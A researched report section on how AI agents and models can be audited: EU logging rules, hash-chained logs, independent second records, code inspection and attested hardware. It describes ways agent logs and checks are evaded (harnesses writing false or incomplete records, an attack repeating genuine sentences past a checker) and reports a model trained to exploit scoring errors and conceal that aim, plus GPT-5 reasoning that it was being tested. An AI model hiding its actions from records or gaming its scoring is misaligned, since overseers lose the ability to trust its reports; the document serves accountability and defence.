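The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs must help people with tasks such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models, the Act leaves the contents to the provider and to technical standards that are still unfinished.

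Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. A system already in service on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches a credit assessment model in November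 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore avoid the logging duty for years.

Six months is also short, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period may end before anyone notices an attack prepared in small steps. Legal disputes can take even longer. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory over Dun & Bradstreet and the EU Court's ruling on the explanation she was owed.

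### Chained entries

A checksum like the robot recorder's reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. A hash chain makes tampering harder to hide by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry.

Suppose the bank logs three applicants' scores of 4, 5 and 7. In a toy chain, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new score and keeps the remainder after division by 23. Starting from zero, the fingerprints are 4, 22 and 20. If the bank later changes the first score to 5, they become 5, 9 and 5. Anyone who noted the final 20 can see that something has changed. But if nobody outside the bank noted it, the bank can recalculate the whole chain and present it as the original. (Real chains use hash functions, for which nobody can work out a second edit that restores the old ending.)

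In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log for agents that combines the fingerprints of every 100 entries into one and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. To test it, they edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Linking each entry to the next was not enough to detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry could reveal them. Combining the entries in batches made those changes detectable. Only publication exposed an operator who showed different histories to different people.

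The protection added little overhead. Each entry took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. The tests used mostly invented workloads, and the dollar figures depend on fees that fluctuate. The two sides don't need a blockchain if they agree beforehand on someone they trust, such as a time-stamping service, but somebody outside the company has to hold the fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator controls does not, by itself, remove the need to trust the operator.

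### A sealed log can be false

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a record, but it can't show that the record was true when written. In most agents, the records are written by the harness, the program that passes text between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain verified all 28 records because nobody had altered them after the harness wrote them.

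Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of a set of 28 runs. The log's entries were all true, but a reader had no way to tell that anything was missing.

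Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. A majority vote among three human readers detected 37 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the originals. The best model detected 49 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that an auditor, however skilled, cannot rule out omissions from a log by reading the log alone. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot certify that a person approved every email. Signing the log doesn't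 help, because the signature is valid in both cases.

### What a second record adds

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The agent, a server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway through which every external email must pass each keep a log. For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server's log shows that a person approved both before the agent sent it. For another, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the server's log is complete and contains no permission, which disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so nobody can determine whether a person approved it.

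Supporting the claim requires a complete set of good emails, because a single bad one would refute it. The records also don't show what the person who approved an email understood. A user who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day provides very little oversight, even though the logs are excellent.

Dai and colleagues built a working version of such a second record. It was kept outside the harness and logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then checked this record and the harness's own against each other. Using rules fixed before the runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 unaltered records, it never wrongly reported invented text, and the omissions it reported were real gaps left by SWE-agent.

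An attacker who knew the rules could still get past the first version by repeating a genuine sentence where it did not belong. All 35 such attempts succeeded, but a one-line fix stopped them. The researchers also had a harness report to the model that a failed test had passed, and write the same false result in its record. The message log then contained the false result too, but the process log showed that the test had failed, which exposed all 11 cases. The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, much shorter than the sessions in which agents do the most damage.

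None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Users can sometimes assemble such a record themselves, because the company that supplies the model may have its own copy of every exchange. For 708 calls to GPT-5.5, the provider's copies matched the ledger exactly. In the PocketOS case, an investigator could in principle compare Cursor's log with Anthropic's and Railway's. Comparing records is a weaker check when one company fills every role, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, although Hugging Face had its own record of the break-in.

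### Storage and privacy

The second record in Dai and colleagues' test needed only 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Storage is therefore manageable. Privacy is the harder problem, since a complete log contains everything a user typed and everything the agent opened.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry with its own key and keep only fingerprints in the chain. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys. The scheme works while the company cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every entry in it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes how a company can later erase the encrypted text while keeping the chain verifiable. The log still shows that a decision took place and what it was. Whether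 this satisfies the GDPR depends on what the remaining data reveal about a person.

The flight recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid their customers to log it. Pustozerova and colleagues want every token of it logged. The omission does little harm in a dispute about who authorised an action, but a lot when the question is why the agent acted, as it was after the Hugging Face attack.

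Retention policies limit which logs are available to investigators. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic by default stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing, which gives them more privacy but removes most of their chance of finding out what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period by default, and longer where an agent handles money or has access to sensitive accounts.

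Companies can also record more than they publish. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a rival might attack a system just to force its owner to disclose secrets in the incident report. They point to European aviation, where reporting is mandatory but authorities must remove identifying details and must not blame the reporter.

### Code rooms and escrow

Even a complete log of the bank's decisions might not record a filter that refuses everyone from one district before the scoring starts. Somebody has to read the software to find it. American patent courts have long used source-code rooms for this. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room at the owner's lawyers' office. The other side's expert can read and search the code there but may copy only limited extracts, on paper.

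Two inspections of Toyota's engine-control software show what such a reading can achieve. NASA engineers examined the code for the US government after reports of runaway cars, and in 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause but could not rule one out. Michael Barr, an expert for the victims of a fatal crash in Oklahoma, then studied it under similar restrictions. He testified in 2013 that it had faults that could open the throttle and disable a safety check. The jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million, and the parties settled before it could add punitive damages. Barr had shown that the software could fail in this way, which is easier than showing that such a failure caused the crash.

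The most thorough long-running programme was probably the centre that the Chinese company Huawei opened in England in 2010, where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment for the British government. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by a British security official supervised it. In 2019 the board reported serious faults in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some of them old. Customers would not have learned this from using the product. British officials attributed the faults to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.

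The inspectors also could not reliably show that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks, because building the software twice gave different results. This problem matters for any secret system.

Escrow can preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it under agreed conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI provider could deposit each version of a model in the same way and let investigators use it after an accident. Storage would be easy, since the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up only about two terabytes, but the weights would be a tempting target for thieves. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it keeps them itself, so an investigator would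 still need Anthropic's permission to use them.

An auditor can also work remotely by sending the provider a program that analyses the secret data. The provider reviews the program, runs it on its own machines and returns only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this, tested the approach with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, where outside researchers studied the recommendation systems without taking away users' data. Remote analysis exposes less than a visit does, but the auditor will find it hard to follow an unexpected clue because she must submit each question for approval.

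### Auditors at AI companies

One experiment suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find a hidden aim. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high marks from the system that scored it, even by exploiting that system's errors, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only exchange messages with it failed. The advantage may be smaller in real cases, because the training data described the scoring errors openly and a search could find them. The result is also weak evidence about auditors without such access in general, because only one team worked that way.

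METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, is a less artificial example. OpenAI let METR read the full reasoning behind some of the model's answers, which customers never see. In some of this reasoning, the model wrote that it was probably being tested and named METR as the likely tester. OpenAI also answered a list of METR's questions about how it had developed the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

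The later inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also showed that such terms matter as much as the technical access. Ezell and colleagues recommend arranging access before an accident. Investigators would visit the provider's offices or use a special interface, and they would have technical support and the same model version and surrounding software as in the incident. A provider that agreed to this in advance would find it harder to choose the dates and questions once it knew what had gone wrong. No general law yet obliges AI companies to accept such visits from private auditors, so even the companies that most need inspecting can decline.

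### Chips that vouch for their software

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs code privately and can attest to which code it ran. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When a program loads, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint. A customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, so nobody can replay an old answer. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one she expects.

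This could solve the problem that troubled Huawei's inspectors. If an inspector read the bank's scoring software, found no filter by district, and published the software's fingerprint, the refused applicant's letter could come with a signed statement that the same software calculated her score of 4. She would learn nothing about the weights from the statement, which, like a cryptographic proof, covers only the calculation.

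The main attraction of trusted hardware is speed. Zhu and colleagues at Phala, which sells this kind of computing, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024. Typical requests to language models took less than 7 percent longer, and the largest models barely slowed down. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip. Nvidia says its next generation runs at nearly full speed with the protection on. By comparison, Song's cryptographic proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

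Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using the same hardware to protect logs, though they have not built this yet. If every tool call had to pass through an attested program that recorded it, an operator could not secretly switch the recording off.

The best-known system in public use is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a log that it can add to but not change. The phone sends its data only to servers that attest to running one of these versions. Researchers can download the software and look for faults, and Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding them.

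Apple built the system for privacy, which limits its use for tracing. The servers delete each request after answering it and keep no log of its contents. A user who gets a harmful answer can use the published log to narrow down which software produced it, but neither she nor Apple can look up the exchange unless she saved it.

Attested audits are at an earlier stage. Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype in 2025 that runs safety tests on Llama 3.1 inside a trusted execution environment, which hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the provider. The chip signs the result together with the model's fingerprint, so a customer could later check that the model answering her is the one that passed the tests. OpenMined ran a similar pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using the old GPT-2 in place of a secret model. Neither trial tried to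 explain why a model gave a particular answer.

### Forged attestations

Attestation shifts the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's maker. Song raises the objection that the customer must rely on the maker's keys, the chip's built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from its physical behaviour.

That reliance looked less safe in October 2025, when researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) that use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost from about $50 to $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered signing keys from current server processors, which let the researchers forge attestations that passed the official checks. TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the processor beside them. In January 2026 researchers at the German centre CISPA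 described StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors that requires control of the host machine's software but no added hardware. AMD issued a fix for it.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that they do not claim their products resist someone with physical access to the machine. This limit is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears outsiders. It is a serious weakness when the purpose is to check the provider, because the provider or its landlord has physical access. Attestation from an honest bank is still good evidence that the bank has not mixed up versions, but if the bank is willing to cheat and can hire an engineer, the machine would have to be kept somewhere the bank cannot reach.

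### The measures compared

The table gives the position at the end of 2026.

| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | Who must be trusted | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | What went in, what came out and which actions followed, sometimes with the reasoning | The operator, and investigators who obtain access | Whoever writes the log, unless an independent record confirms it | Ordinary logs are common and hash chains are cheap, but independent second records for agents are experimental |
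| Supervised inspection | Code, weights, training data or transcripts, within the agreed limits | A few auditors or experts, who publish conclusions | The auditors, and the provider to show them the system it really uses | Routine for source code in lawsuits, voluntary and negotiated case by case at AI companies |
| Trusted execution environments | The fingerprint of the software that ran | Anyone who can check the signature | The chip's maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and whoever inspected the software | In commercial use for privacy, with attested audits at the prototype stage |
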